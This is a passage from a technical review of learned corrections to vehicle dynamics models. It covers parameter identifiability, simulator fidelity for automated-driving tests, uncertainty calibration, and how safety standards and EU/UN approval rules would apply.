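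| Unconstrained | 11.0 and 11.8 s | 0.325° | 0.256° |
| Constrained | 6.5 and 7.1 s | 0.183° | 0.179° |

With the unconstrained correction, the filter found almost the whole change, but four to five seconds late, which is roughly 100 metres of road at 80 km/h. The sideslip estimate was least accurate during this delay. The researchers did not run this test with the larger corrections, which had lost more of their response.

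### On a real car

For the real-car test, Ji and colleagues used public recordings of an electric Hyundai IONIQ 5 on dry asphalt at up to 50 km/h. An optical sensor measured the true sideslip. They trained on six drives and tested on four others.

Nobody had changed the tyres in these recordings, so the researchers changed the model. They multiplied the filter's nominal stiffness by factors from 0.8 to 1.25 and checked whether the scale factors moved back to compensate. If the nominal value is 25 per cent too high, for example, the scale factor should fall by 20 per cent. These are the results with 430 parameters, averaged over ten sets of random functions:

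| Correction | Sideslip error | Front response | Rear response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79° | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Unconstrained | 0.79° | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Constrained | 0.83° | 0.88 | 0.70 |

The constraint again preserved most of the response, but neither correction improved the average sideslip error. Across the ten sets, the error ranged from 0.69 to 0.92 degrees without the constraint and from 0.77 to 0.91 degrees with it, so the 0.04-degree difference between the averages is small compared with the variation between sets. On this evidence, the filter without any correction would be the best choice for the car.

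The tyres may explain why the improvement seen in simulation disappeared. The car reached sideslip angles of about 10 degrees, where the force from real tyres has levelled off but the force in the filter's linear tyre model keeps rising. The constraint would stop the correction from learning part of this levelling off, because it resembles a loss of stiffness.

The real-car test also differs from a change of tyres on the road because the researchers refitted the correction for each factor, so the training errors already reflected the wrong stiffness. They tested tyres that soften after training only in simulation. An engineer could test this on a real car by fitting the correction once, then mounting softer tyres on one axle and comparing the new estimate with the stiffness calculated from the optical sensor. Djeumou and colleagues swapped tyres on the Supra, which shows that such a change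 is practical, although they did it to test how quickly a model could be refitted.

The training data has a further problem. The car turned mostly in one direction, so the researchers added a mirrored copy of each drive, with the signs of steering, yaw rate and lateral acceleration reversed. Mirroring is reasonable for tyre errors, which reverse with the direction of the bend. But a side wind that pushes the car outwards in a left bend becomes, in the copy, a wind that pushes it outwards in a right bend, so the two drives together look like the effect of softer tyres.

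### Why more data does not settle it

Statisticians knew this problem before engineers met it in cars. In 2001 Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed a way to fit the parameters of an imperfect computer model, a task called calibration:

measurement = model(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

Here θ is the physical parameter and δ is the model discrepancy, an unknown function for everything the model leaves out, represented by a Gaussian process. A learned correction has the same role in a vehicle model.

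O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, illustrates the difficulty with a simple machine. It turns effort x into work y, and the model is y = βx. The true β is 0.65, but friction takes a growing share, so the machine really produces

y = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

A straight line fitted to 91 measurements with x between 0.1 and 4 gives β = 0.571, with a standard deviation of 0.012. The true value is more than six standard deviations away, and more data reduces the uncertainty around the wrong value. With unlimited data, the estimate is 0.565 for this range of x and 0.529 for x between 2 and 6.

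Adding δ makes predictions accurate within the range of the data, but β remains uncertain however many measurements there are, because every value of β fits. For any β, setting δ to the difference between the real machine's output and the line βx makes the sum exactly right. *Deep Grey-Box Modeling With Adaptive Data-Driven Models* (Takeishi and Kalousis, 2022) likewise proves that a flexible enough neural network can bring the training error to practically the same level whatever the physical parameters.

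Only additional knowledge can separate the parameter from the correction. In the machine example, Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, recovered the true value of β only with realistic assumptions about δ. O'Hagan's version assumes that the friction loss is zero at zero effort, has zero slope there, and grows with effort. This works because β is defined as the slope at zero effort. Cornering stiffness is likewise the slope of the tyre curve at zero slip, so a correction for the bend in the curve should have zero value and zero slope there. These conditions would be wrong for a side wind, which pushes the car even at zero slip.

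### The smallest correction

Without such knowledge, engineers use general rules to choose among the many equally good fits. Yin and colleagues, whose pendulum test appeared in the discussion of DELTA, choose the physical parameters that leave the smallest possible contribution for the network:

minimise ‖F_a‖, subject to F_p + F_a matching the data

F_p is the physical part and F_a is the network. Yin and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this problem has exactly one solution, in which F_p is the physical model closest to the true system.

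The rule works well when the missing effect is unlike anything the physical model can produce. In a simulation of chemicals that react and spread, the physical model included only the spreading. When fitted alone, it got the spreading rates wrong by 67.6 per cent. Adding a network without the rule reduced the error to 6.4 per cent, and adding the rule reduced it to 2.3 per cent.

The rule fails in the machine example because it always assigns to the parameter whatever the parameter can explain, even if friction is the real cause. The friction term with the smallest sum of squares is what remains after the best straight-line fit, so the rule gives β = 0.565.

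During training, *DynSSM* penalises both large changes to the physical coefficients and large differences between the final prediction and the physics-only one. When either a coefficient change or the learned correction could account for an error, most of it ends up in whichever has the weaker penalty. The penalty weights therefore partly determine how much of the car's behaviour is attributed to the coefficients and how much to the correction.

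### Corrections orthogonal to the physics

Ji and colleagues take their constraint from a second rule, which the statistician Plumlee introduced for calibration in 2017. *Model Error Embedding with Orthogonal Gaussian Processes* (2026) describes the rule, which requires the correction δ to be orthogonal to the derivative of the model with respect to each parameter. In the machine example the derivative is x, so the sum of x times δ must be zero. This is also the condition for a least-squares line, so the result is again 0.565. The two rules always agree when the parameters enter the model linearly and the size of the correction is measured as a sum of squares, because the smallest correction is then orthogonal to those derivatives.

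Kon, Bruijnen and colleagues (2022), in *Physics-Guided Neural Networks for Feedforward Control*, turned orthogonality into a training penalty. They work on precision machines, where software computes the input needed for a planned movement. They show that adding a network makes the physical coefficients harder to find, even with data that would be sufficient without it. Suppose the true input is 5 times the position and the training movements use only positive positions. The combined model can then fit the data perfectly with a physical coefficient of 7 and a network that supplies −2 times the position. At negative positions the network may return zero, which leaves the model wrong by 40 per cent. Their penalty gives this solution a higher training loss than the one with the true coefficient.

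Györök, Hoekstra and colleagues (2025), in *Orthogonal projection-based regularization for efficient model augmentation*, applied the penalty to a single-track model of a simulated small electric car. They fitted the physical parameters and a neural network together, on figure-of-eight and circular paths at 12 speeds. The test error was 3.45 per cent of the signals' standard deviation without the penalty and 3.00 per cent with it, compared with 37.9 per cent for the physical model alone and 2.12 per cent for a network without physics. The penalty's weight needs tuning, because too large a weight makes the model less accurate and too small a weight has no effect.

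Doubling the car's mass, its yaw inertia and every force coefficient in this model leaves the predicted motion unchanged. Driving data therefore cannot determine these values separately, with or without the penalty, and only their ratios could have physical meaning.

### When orthogonality gives the wrong cause

Györök, Schoukens and colleagues (2025), in *Orthogonal-by-construction augmentation of physics-based input-output models*, remove the penalty weight by building orthogonality into the model, as Ji and colleagues do for the filter. They also derive how wrong the physical parameters will be. For noise-free data that the model fits exactly, the error has the size of

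(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ Δ

Φ contains the effect of each parameter on the predictions, and Δ contains the effect of the missing force. The parameters are exactly right only if ΦᵀΔ = 0, that is, only if the missing force, as well as the correction, is orthogonal to the physics in the training data.

The condition depends on how the car was driven. Take the 600 N side wind from the left in bends that need 4,500 N of tyre force. Relative to stiffness, Φ is +4,500 N in a left bend and −4,500 N in a right bend, while Δ is −600 N in both. If p is the share of the data from left bends, the formula gives a stiffness error of

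−(600 / 4,500) × (2p − 1)

With only left bends, the estimated stiffness is 13 per cent too low, and the correction contains none of the 600 N wind force. With three left bends for every right bend, the estimate is 7 per cent too low. With equal numbers of left and right bends, the estimate is correct and the correction contains the full 600 N. The bounds in Deep Dynamics would allow all of these errors.

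When engineers have some idea of the missing force, Györök and colleagues suggest designing experiments to meet the condition. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) similarly recommends using data from several operating conditions to reduce confounding. For a steady wind, driving equally in both directions is enough.

Banking is harder to handle. If every bend on a road tilts inwards, gravity looks like better tyres in left and right bends alike, as with the drifting cars. The products in ΦᵀΔ then all have the same sign, so they cannot cancel, whatever mixture of bends and speeds the data contains. Driving the road in the opposite direction does not help, because the bends still tilt inwards. The rule will always overestimate tyre stiffness, so the engineer has to measure the tilt and add gravity to the nominal model before fitting a correction.

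The opposite mistake comes from holding the parameters near their nominal values, as some earlier penalties do. The correction then absorbs any real change in the tyres. The rules therefore suit different situations:

| Rule | Where an error goes if both parts could explain it | When this is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keep parameters near nominal | The correction | The tyres have changed |
| Smallest correction | The parameters | A missing force resembles a tyre change |
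| Correction orthogonal to the physics | The parameters | A missing force resembles a tyre change |
| Realistic assumptions about the missing force | Depends on the assumptions | The assumptions are wrong |

Takeishi and Kalousis suggest examining a rule before relying on the value it gives. They train one network to work with many values of the physical parameters, then plot how well each value satisfies the rule. If the plot is nearly flat, the data and the rule together do not determine the parameter, and engineers should not interpret its estimated value. For a car, one could plot the size of the correction against the assumed stiffness. Even a sharp minimum could be in the wrong place, as it would be on the banked road.

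## Learned corrections in simulators used to test automated driving

A controller or estimator gets a new measurement every few hundredths of a second. If its learned correction is wrong, the next measurement brings its estimate back to the car's true state. A simulator has no real car to measure. Its vehicle model computes each state from the previous one, so errors in the correction build up and can change the outcome of a safety test.

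According to Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a simulator that is harsher than reality causes false alarms, which waste engineers' time. One that is more benign creates "false confidence", because a driving system can pass in it and then fail on the road. They reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality, and only 61 reported measures from more than one of four categories: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes.

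Vehicle models can easily make a controller look better than it is. In *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*, Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues (2026) ran the controller that had driven a real race car around Monza on simulated cars of varying detail, 30 times each. With every model except one with 10 per cent less grip, the simulated car tended to stray less from its path than the real car had. The single-track model and the models with simplified tyres got the largest deviation wrong by 0.3 to 0.4 m, or more than 40 per cent. Near the limit of grip, that 10 per cent change in grip affected the result over 18 times more than any simplification of the model. A correction for a simulator therefore has to get grip right, and data from gentle driving contain little information about grip.

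### DRF: replaying city driving

*DRF* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) is an early example from Baidu, whose Apollo platform includes a simulator for automated driving. It corrects an existing vehicle model, a very small neural network whose outputs the software adds up to get a position. A second neural network compresses the last second of throttle, brake and steering commands, together with speed, acceleration and heading, into a few numbers. A sparse Gaussian process, which works from a limited number of representative points, then uses these numbers to predict the position error and its uncertainty.

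The training data came from a Lincoln MKZ saloon on urban roads. Jiang and colleagues sorted it into 102 categories of speed and command, and sampled them evenly so that common situations would not dominate. They count 330,012 one-second windows as about 92 hours of driving, but neighbouring windows share 85 per cent of their samples, so the windows may come from as little as 14 hours. They put four fifths of the windows in each category into training and the rest into validation. Unless they kept neighbouring windows in the same set, most validation windows have a near-copy in the training data.

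The separate test drives are better evidence. They consist of eight short manoeuvres, such as turns, U-turns and zigzags, and a ten-minute route through Sunnyvale, California. The researchers fed the recorded commands into the model and compared its path with the satellite-measured one. These are the mean position errors for the eight manoeuvres:

| Model | First second | First 10 s | Whole drive, about 60 s |
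|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based model | 0.30 m | 7.3 m | 73.6 m |
| Existing network | 0.26 m | 4.3 m | 34.0 m |
| Existing network with the best correction | 0.07 m | 1.0 m | 5.1 m |

The correction removes 85 per cent of the existing network's error over the whole drive, but an error of 5 metres still puts the car in the wrong lane. It also corrects only the position, so the simulated car can still point in the wrong direction. Jiang and colleagues chose the eight manoeuvres to represent normal driving, and none includes an emergency swerve or a skid.

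### DyTR: another simulator as the real car

Miao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Learning towards High-fidelity Vehicle Dynamics Modeling with Transformer*, use a network called DyTR to correct a single-track model of an electric car with four separately driven and steered wheels. DyTR is a transformer, a neural network that learns which parts of its input matter for each output. It takes the car's mass, the single-track model's next prediction, and the last 15 samples of that model's velocities and of the torque and steering commands at each wheel. It outputs corrections to forward speed, sideways speed and yaw motion.

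The "real" car in this study is a detailed model in the commercial simulator CarSim. Miao and colleagues generated the commands as sine waves and checked all the data by hand to keep the car stable, which probably removed most driving near the limit of grip. They trained on 626,472 samples from 28 driving conditions and nine masses. The two test sets contain 67,122 samples each:

| Reduction in the physical model's error | Same 28 conditions, new mass | New conditions, new mass |
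|---|---|---|
| Average error | 92.3% | 59.9% |
| Largest error | 81% | 23% |

The first column mostly tests whether DyTR can interpolate between masses. The second is more relevant to a simulator, because a new driving system will create new conditions. DyTR's average error in forward speed under new conditions was 0.071 m/s, more than four times its error under familiar ones. The largest errors, which matter most for safety, fell by less than a quarter. These figures may be optimistic, because Miao and colleagues compared network sizes and history lengths on the same two test sets.

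The physical model helps with generalisation. A version of the network that received the mass but no prediction from the physical model had a forward speed error of 0.44 m/s under the new conditions, compared with 0.13 m/s for the physical model alone.

Another obstacle to using DyTR in a simulator is that its corrections do not change the physical model's state. In the study, the physical model runs on its own from start to finish, and the network adds a correction to each output. This works when the commands are fixed in advance. In a safety test, the driving system would choose its commands from the corrected state, while the physical model would continue from its uncorrected state. The two states could drift further apart than they did in training.

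### A real car that moves as the model predicts

Vehicle-in-the-loop testing puts a real car into a simulated scene. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) explains that this should reduce the "actuation gap", the difference between simulated and real vehicle dynamics. But on the platform in *A Probabilistic Lateral Motion Prediction Model with Improved Response Fidelity* (November 2026), a vehicle model computes the sideways position and heading that the platform must follow, so these commands reintroduce the model's errors.

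The nominal model is a single-track model with linear tyres. A recurrent network reads the last 0.1 seconds of steering, speed, lateral acceleration a_y and yaw rate r, and predicts corrections to a_y and r. It also predicts how uncertain the two corrections are and how strongly their errors are correlated. The correlation matters because sideways speed depends on a small difference between two large terms:

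dv_y/dt = a_y − v_x r

At 100 km/h, a yaw-rate error of 0.1 degrees per second changes the right-hand side by 0.05 m/s². If the error lasts five seconds and nothing opposes it, the sideways speed is wrong by 0.24 m/s. Errors in a_y and r can cancel when they occur together, so treating them as independent would give the wrong uncertainty.

The researchers trained the network on simulated runs of up to 100 steps, or one second, in which each prediction became the input for the next. They also penalised errors in the accumulated sideways speed. The data came from 46 recordings of a real car, 44 of lane changes and two of slaloms. The researchers used 33 recordings for training, seven for validation and six for testing. They kept each recording whole so that no test window overlaps a training window.

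The table compares errors when the model restarts from a measurement at every step with errors when it runs freely:

| Model | Sideways speed, one step | Position, 4 to 5 s free run | Position, 24 s free run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-track model alone | not given | 1.24 m | 25.4 m |
| Correction trained on single steps | 0.012 m/s | 0.93 m | 6.1 m |
| Correction trained on 100 steps | 0.012 m/s | 0.48 m | 2.8 m |
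| Adapted version of Deep Dynamics | 0.005 m/s | 0.60 m | 21.7 m |

Deep Dynamics has the smallest one-step error, but after 24 seconds its position error is almost eight times that of the correction trained on 100 steps. A controller that replans from fresh measurements might do well with Deep Dynamics, but a simulator would not. The 24-second column comes from a single recording, so the exact ratio is unreliable.

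The test drives are separate from the training drives but closely resemble them, because nearly all of them are lane changes. The model takes the car's speed as given and has no brake input, so it is poorly suited to testing hard braking in a bend. The reference positions come from adding up the recorded motion rather than from an independent measurement. The researchers have not yet tried the model on the platform.

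### How often the error exceeds the stated uncertainty

Of the three corrections, only DyTR has no uncertainty estimate. A tester could use the estimates from the other two to check whether a driving system would still pass if the simulated car behaved somewhat differently. This works only if the uncertainty is calibrated, meaning that errors fall outside the stated range as often as predicted. If errors are normally distributed, 4.6 per cent should fall outside two standard deviations and 0.3 per cent outside three.

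| Predicted quantity | Band (standard deviations) | Expected outside | Observed outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRF, position in x | 2 | 4.6% | 23.0% |
| DRF, position in y | 2 | 4.6% | 0.9% |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop model, yaw rate | 3 | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop model, sideways speed | 3 | 0.3% | 6.0% |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop model, sideways position | 3 | 0.3% | 8.4% |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop model, heading | 3 | 0.3% | 31.5% |

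DRF is overconfident in one direction and too cautious in the other, so scaling both bands by the same factor would not fix it. In the vehicle-in-the-loop model, the yaw rate is almost calibrated, but the heading, which is the yaw rate added up over time, is far from calibrated. The likely reason, as with the ETH race cars, is that the calculation treats the error at each step as independent of the last. The yaw-rate band implies a standard deviation of about 0.84 degrees per second. An error of that size lasting a full second would put the predicted heading off by 0.84 degrees, but the heading band extends only about 0.21 degrees to either side on average.

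These figures also come from one-second windows of familiar manoeuvres, so they don't show how often the error would leave the band after ten seconds or in a skid.

### Commands that nobody drove

Researchers test both DRF and the vehicle-in-the-loop model by replaying recorded commands and checking whether the simulated car follows the recorded path. In a safety test, however, the driving system chooses its own commands, and the simulator must predict how the car would respond to them.

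An invented example shows how a model can pass the replay and fail the safety test. The 1,500 kg car from the earlier examples travels along a straight road at 20 m/s, and a steady wind from the left pushes on it with 600 N, at a point 0.3 m ahead of the centre of gravity. To stay in lane, the driver holds the steering 0.1 degrees to the left. From this steering angle, the nominal model predicts a left turn of 0.7 degrees per second, but the car goes straight. Two corrections remove the error:

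- **Correction A** subtracts 0.7 degrees per second whatever the steering does, which amounts to a constant push from the wind.
- **Correction B** cancels the effect of small steering angles, as if the steering had some play in it.

Both corrections reproduce the recording exactly. A faulty driving system that never compensates for wind then holds the steering straight. With correction A, the simulated car veers about a metre to the right within three seconds and leaves its lane, as the real car would in that wind. With correction B, it continues straight ahead, and the faulty system passes. More recordings of the same kind would not help distinguish the two corrections, because every driver who stays in lane has to steer against the wind.

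DyTR's second test set comes closest to testing new commands. Its conditions were new, and nobody adjusted the sine waves in response to the car's motion. But the car was simulated and had no unknown forces acting on it.

*VehDyn* (2026), a benchmark for models that generate driving video, reports a related problem. Some of these models produce physically feasible motion that hardly responds to the commanded manoeuvre. Most still reproduce the car's rough path, so comparing paths barely separates good models from bad ones.

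Errors in a learned simulator are harder to notice when the driving system is also trained in it. *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning* (2026) trains and evaluates driving policies in the same learned vehicle model, with an added correction for icy roads. As with *CAPE*, a policy that exploits an error in the model would also score well in the evaluation. The policy therefore has to be tested on an independent car, real or simulated.

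### An experiment on one car and one road

Engineers could test a correction's response to new commands on a closed track, with a robot to work the steering and pedals. A suitable experiment would have five steps:

1. **Train on ordinary driving.** The engineers record normal driving and mild manoeuvres, fit the correction and freeze it. They hold out whole types of manoeuvre, such as braking in a bend and a fast left-right swerve.

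2. **Branch from the same state.** The robot brings the car to a marked line at the same speed each time. It then carries out one of several fixed command sequences, in random order and about ten times each. One sequence simply holds the steering straight. The commands must not react to the car, because otherwise they would compensate for the wind, as the driver did in the example.

3. **Compare the differences between branches.** The simulator receives only the state at the line and the commands. Wind and banking affect all the branches, so subtracting the path with straight steering from the path of the swerve removes most of their effect, at least while the tyres are far from their limit. What remains tests the response to steering. The runs with straight steering test the missing force, and would expose correction B at once. The scores need comparison with the nominal model, with the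 spread between repeated runs, and with a trivial baseline such as constant velocities.

4. **Check the uncertainty.** The engineers count how many held-out runs leave the stated band, separately for each manoeuvre and time horizon.

5. **Put the driving system in the loop.** The system drives the same manoeuvres on the track and in the simulator. So does a deliberately worse version, for example one that steers a few tenths of a second late. The number that matters most is how many runs pass in the simulator and fail on the track.

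Parts of this already exist. *Physics-Informed Neural State-Space Modeling of Battery-Electric Vehicle Dynamics* (2026), a study of simulated parking, tests its model on complete manoeuvres held out of training. It also plots the error against the number of training drives. The error was still falling at 12, which suggests that more data would have helped.

Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, argue that tests should vary physical parameters that stayed fixed in training and use pass criteria that were not part of the training objective. On the track, that could mean adding load or changing tyres. In their tests, the simulation matched the real car's heading change, sideslip and yaw rate, but not its forces or roll. Such a simulator could support a claim that the car stays in its lane, but not that it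 won't roll over.

For the last step, Riedmaier, Schneider and colleagues (2020) show how to include the model's error in the verdict in *Model Validation and Scenario Selection for Virtual-Based Homologation of Automated Vehicles*. They tested a lane-keeping system on German roads and in simulation, and measured the smallest distance between the car's edge and the lane marking. They repeated 17 scenarios in both settings and recorded separately how far the simulation was too optimistic and too pessimistic. From these errors they estimated a safety margin for any speed and lateral acceleration, and subtracted it from the simulated distance in 62 new scenarios. The simulation was mostly pessimistic, by 0.1 to 0.3 m, and too optimistic by at most 0.04 m. The margin changed only one of the 62 verdicts.

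Such a margin covers only the conditions of the real drives. If all the drives were on calm days, it does not allow for wind. The number of runs also limits what the comparison can establish. If 30 runs fail on the track and all 30 also fail in the simulator, the simulator could still pass up to about one in ten unsafe runs of the same kind, at 95 per cent confidence.

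## Safety standards and vehicle approval applied to a learned correction

Safety standards and approval rules require the manufacturer to identify what could go wrong and show that the car copes with it. They do not set a maximum prediction error for a vehicle model, including one with a learned correction.

Suppose an automated road car's motion predictor has a correction that updates from its own recent errors, as DELTA does, and also estimates the friction coefficient. In bends, the planner keeps sideways acceleration below 4 m/s² for comfort and below 70 per cent of the estimated grip for safety. On a dry road the correction settles on a friction coefficient of 0.8, so only the comfort limit matters, and the car enters a bend of 50 m radius at 14 m/s. Wet leaves on the bend lower the friction coefficient to 0.3, which allows at most 2.9 m/s². The car runs a metre wide of its path after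 about 1.4 seconds. With the right friction value, it would have entered at 10 m/s.

### Four voluntary standards

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the car is in the relevant situation, and how well people could control it. These ratings set a level from A to D, where D requires the strictest development and testing.

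Relevant faults include a software bug that reverses the correction's sign, a memory error in its stored values and a yaw-rate sensor that sticks. A correction that fails just before a bend could kill people, and there is no driver to take over, so the hazard would probably rate C or D. Developing a learned function to that level is hard, but the standard lets engineers divide a safety requirement between independent elements. They could develop the correction to ordinary quality standards if a separate, simpler limiter meets that level.

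ISO 26262 does not cover the wet leaves case, because every component works as designed. ISO 21448 (2022) does, under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Under this standard, engineers look for insufficiencies in a function and the conditions that trigger them, including combinations nobody has thought of yet. Here the insufficiency is that the correction infers friction from past driving, and the trigger is a change of surface. ISO 21448 also covers most of the errors in the earlier cases, such as attributing the effect of a steady wind to softer tyres.

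ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends both approaches to AI components in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It covers the component's whole life, including the data. For the learned correction, the manufacturer would have to justify the range of roads, tyres, loads and weather in the recordings, and explain how the company would detect that conditions in service no longer match them.

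UL 4600, first published in the United States in 2020, covers the evaluation of autonomous products. It centers on the safety case, a structured argument that links safety claims to evidence. It sets no pass mark for driving, so a manufacturer could not meet the standard for this correction by showing only that its prediction error is low.

### The EU approval rules

Unlike these standards, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* is binding law. It has been in force since 2022 and covers fully automated vehicles that operate within a predefined area, on a predefined route, or for automated valet parking. It does not cover private cars that can drive themselves anywhere.

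The regulation makes the same distinction as the two ISO standards. It defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions, and operational safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that arise without a fault. Risk is unreasonable if it is higher than for a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. Human drivers also misjudge wet leaves, so the manufacturer would have to show that a car using the learned correction is no riskier on them than a manually driven one.

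| Requirement in the regulation | What it would mean for the correction |
|---|---|
| List all inputs, their working ranges and their effect on behaviour | Speed, yaw rate, steering and recent errors. An assessor could see that wind and road tilt are missing. |
| Document the data processing of continuous-learning algorithms | Which errors the software stores, which it discards, and how fast old ones fade |
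| Explain any back-up system, how the car changes over to it, and its built-in checks | What makes the software return to the nominal model |
| Describe measures for environmental conditions that affect performance | How the car handles rain, ice and leaves |
| Undergo tests with a simulated fault in any individual unit | Driving with a false yaw rate or corrupted stored values |

The manufacturer must also define the operating conditions for which it designed the system, and the car must recognise when it is about to leave them. The regulation's list of conditions to recognise includes rain, snow, fog, light and road category. Wind, friction and banking aren't on the list, but a manufacturer can add them.

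Where no more specific traffic rule applies, a vehicle with standing or unrestrained passengers must normally keep its combined horizontal acceleration below 2.4 m/s². This limit also protects the passengers when the friction estimate is wrong. Such a shuttle would take the example bend at no more than 11 m/s, and its tyres could get the force they need at that speed, even on the leaves.

The manufacturer may use simulation for scenarios that are hard to test physically, but not to replace the regulation's mandatory physical tests. It has to show the tool's scope, its validity for the scenario, and how well its results agree with physical tests. It also has to state the uncertainty of the results in its application. If the simulator includes a learned correction, agreement with physical tests on dry roads would not establish its validity on wet leaves. If the car's predictor uses the same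 correction, the simulator and predictor may agree because they make the same error.

In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added detailed requirements for valet parking at up to 30 km/h, as a step towards approval in unlimited numbers. Other uses still need approval through a small-series scheme, which allows up to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. For driver assistance, where a person remains responsible, the UN regulation on EUR-Lex has an annex on the credibility of simulation.

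### UN rules that are not yet in force

The UN's vehicle standards forum approved its first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The vote took place on 24 June, and the rules centre on a safety case and a safety management system, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

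The UN Regulation did not come into force with the vote, and as of December 2026 manufacturers cannot yet use it to get a car approved. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July. The countries that are party to the agreement have six months from that date to object, and the draft fails if more than a fifth of them do.

A parallel text, the Global Technical Regulation, gives countries common provisions to adopt into national law. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists its main elements as virtual, track and road testing, a documented safety case, and monitoring after the cars are on the road. GlobalAutoRegs also lists an amendment, proposed on 10 June, that would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. For the correction, one such limitation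 would be that it was trained only on dry roads in calm weather.

It is uncertain how strictly authorities will interpret these texts. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes draft guidance on evidence, with a restructured version due in September 2026.

### A safety argument for the bend

A safety case for the example might run as follows:

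1. The hazard is that the car enters a bend too fast because the correction overestimates grip.
2. The claim is that, within the stated conditions of use, the tyres have grip to spare in every bend, even if the correction is wrong.
3. Two supporting claims carry it. The friction value that sets the speed has an upper limit that the correction cannot raise, and this limit is no higher than the real friction in the bend.
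4. The evidence for the upper limit consists of software tests in which engineers feed the correction extreme values. The evidence that the limit is low enough consists of friction measurements on the actual routes, in different seasons and weather. Track tests then check the whole chain: the correction learns on dry asphalt and the car drives straight onto a slippery bend.
5. The conditions of use name the routes, tyre types, load, highest wind speed and lowest road temperature. The car needs a way to recognise each of them, for example from a weather service.
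6. The fallback is to assume low friction, slow down, and stop if necessary.

The fallback is the weakest step. The EU regulation requires the car to aim for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s² when it stops to reduce risk, except after severe failures. On the leaves, the tyres can supply only 2.9 m/s² for braking and cornering together, so the car has to slow down before the bend. But a car rolling along a straight road at constant speed uses almost no grip, so it cannot measure how much is available. The argument therefore depends mostly on the upper limit. On routes where leaves are likely, that limit has to be about 0.3, which means entering the bend at 10 m/s even on dry days.

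A cautious manufacturer could still let the correction lower the friction estimate but not raise it. This would help on ice, though the manufacturer would give up any extra speed that a higher learned estimate might allow. A camera or a warning from a car ahead could justify a higher limit, but the manufacturer would then need evidence about that source too.

### Evidence for a correction that keeps learning

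If a correction is frozen, the manufacturer tests the same function that it sells, but a correction that learns while driving soon differs from the version tested. DELTA can update its table 25 times a second, and each car in a fleet would have its own values.

Statistical evidence from driving is hard to use when the correction keeps changing. The EU regulation mentions an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation. To support that figure by driving alone, at 95 per cent confidence, a fleet would need about 30 million hours without a fatality, or 1,000 cars driving day and night for 3.4 years. The corrections would change constantly during that time, so the result would apply to the learning process in the conditions the fleet met, not to any particular set of learned values.

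There is also little evidence about unlearning, and the real-car tests in *SPLIT* provided none. A manufacturer would have to change the tyres, load and surface after learning and measure how long the now-wrong correction persists. It would also have to show that the correction doesn't hide a change in the tyres. The larger, unconstrained corrections of Ji and colleagues hid such a change.

Crash investigators also need the learned values. The EU regulation requires that the software version be identifiable for each recorded event, but investigators cannot tell from the version number what the car has learned since. DELTA's table holds only 84 numbers (28 cells with three errors each), so the car could store a copy with every event. The regulation also requires a new identification when a new software version alters a unit's function. It is unclear whether new learned values count as such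 a change, so the approval authority would have to decide.

Manufacturers can keep the safety evidence manageable in three ways. They can freeze the correction and release each update as a tested software version, which delays adaptation to new tyres by weeks or months. They can let the car learn but reset the correction to a tested state at the start of each trip. Or they can limit the learned values and show that the car is safe with any values inside the limits. The third option lets the car keep learning quickly, and the safety evidence covers the limits, which don't change.

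### Limits on the correction while driving

The simplest limit is a cap on the size of the correction. On a 1,500 kg car, a cap of 0.5 m/s² on sideways acceleration corresponds to 750 N, enough to compensate for the 600 N side wind in the earlier examples. With this cap, the correction can add at most 0.5 m/s² to the nominal model's error, whatever it has learned. If nothing opposed that error, it would move the predicted position by 0.25 m after one second and 1 m after two. This cap would be too low for a steeply banked oval, where DELTA had to supply up to 3.5 m/s², so the right value depends on the conditions of use.

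The software should also check the planned forces against the grip limit. In the example bend, a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s² needs 3,000 N at each axle. Each axle carries about 7,360 N, so with a friction coefficient of 0.3 it can supply only 2,200 N, and the software would reject the plan. If the check used the correction's estimate of 0.8, the limit would be 5,900 N and the plan would pass. The check therefore helps only if its friction value comes from a source other than the correction. The controller that used DELTA had no such value, and the car left the track after the simulated loss of grip.

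The software can also predict each step with and without the correction, compare the errors over the last few seconds, and return to the nominal model when the correction performs badly. A GP's uncertainty is a poor trigger for this switch because it stays small in a familiar bend even when leaves cover the road.

Switching off the correction can be unsafe. Fröhlich and colleagues found that a miniature car crashed when they used the aggressive controller settings without the correction that made them possible. A car should therefore slow down while returning to its nominal model, and the software should fade the correction out over about a second, because a sudden change in the predicted path could jerk the steering mid-bend.

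### Safety filters

A cap limits the prediction, while a safety filter sits between the controller and the car and checks each command. The filter passes safe commands through unchanged and replaces unsafe ones with the closest safe alternative. This allows any controller to be used, including a neural network that can't be verified.

Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, built such a filter at ETH Zurich for miniature race cars. At every step it solves a problem much like MPC:

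minimise ‖u_d − u₀‖²

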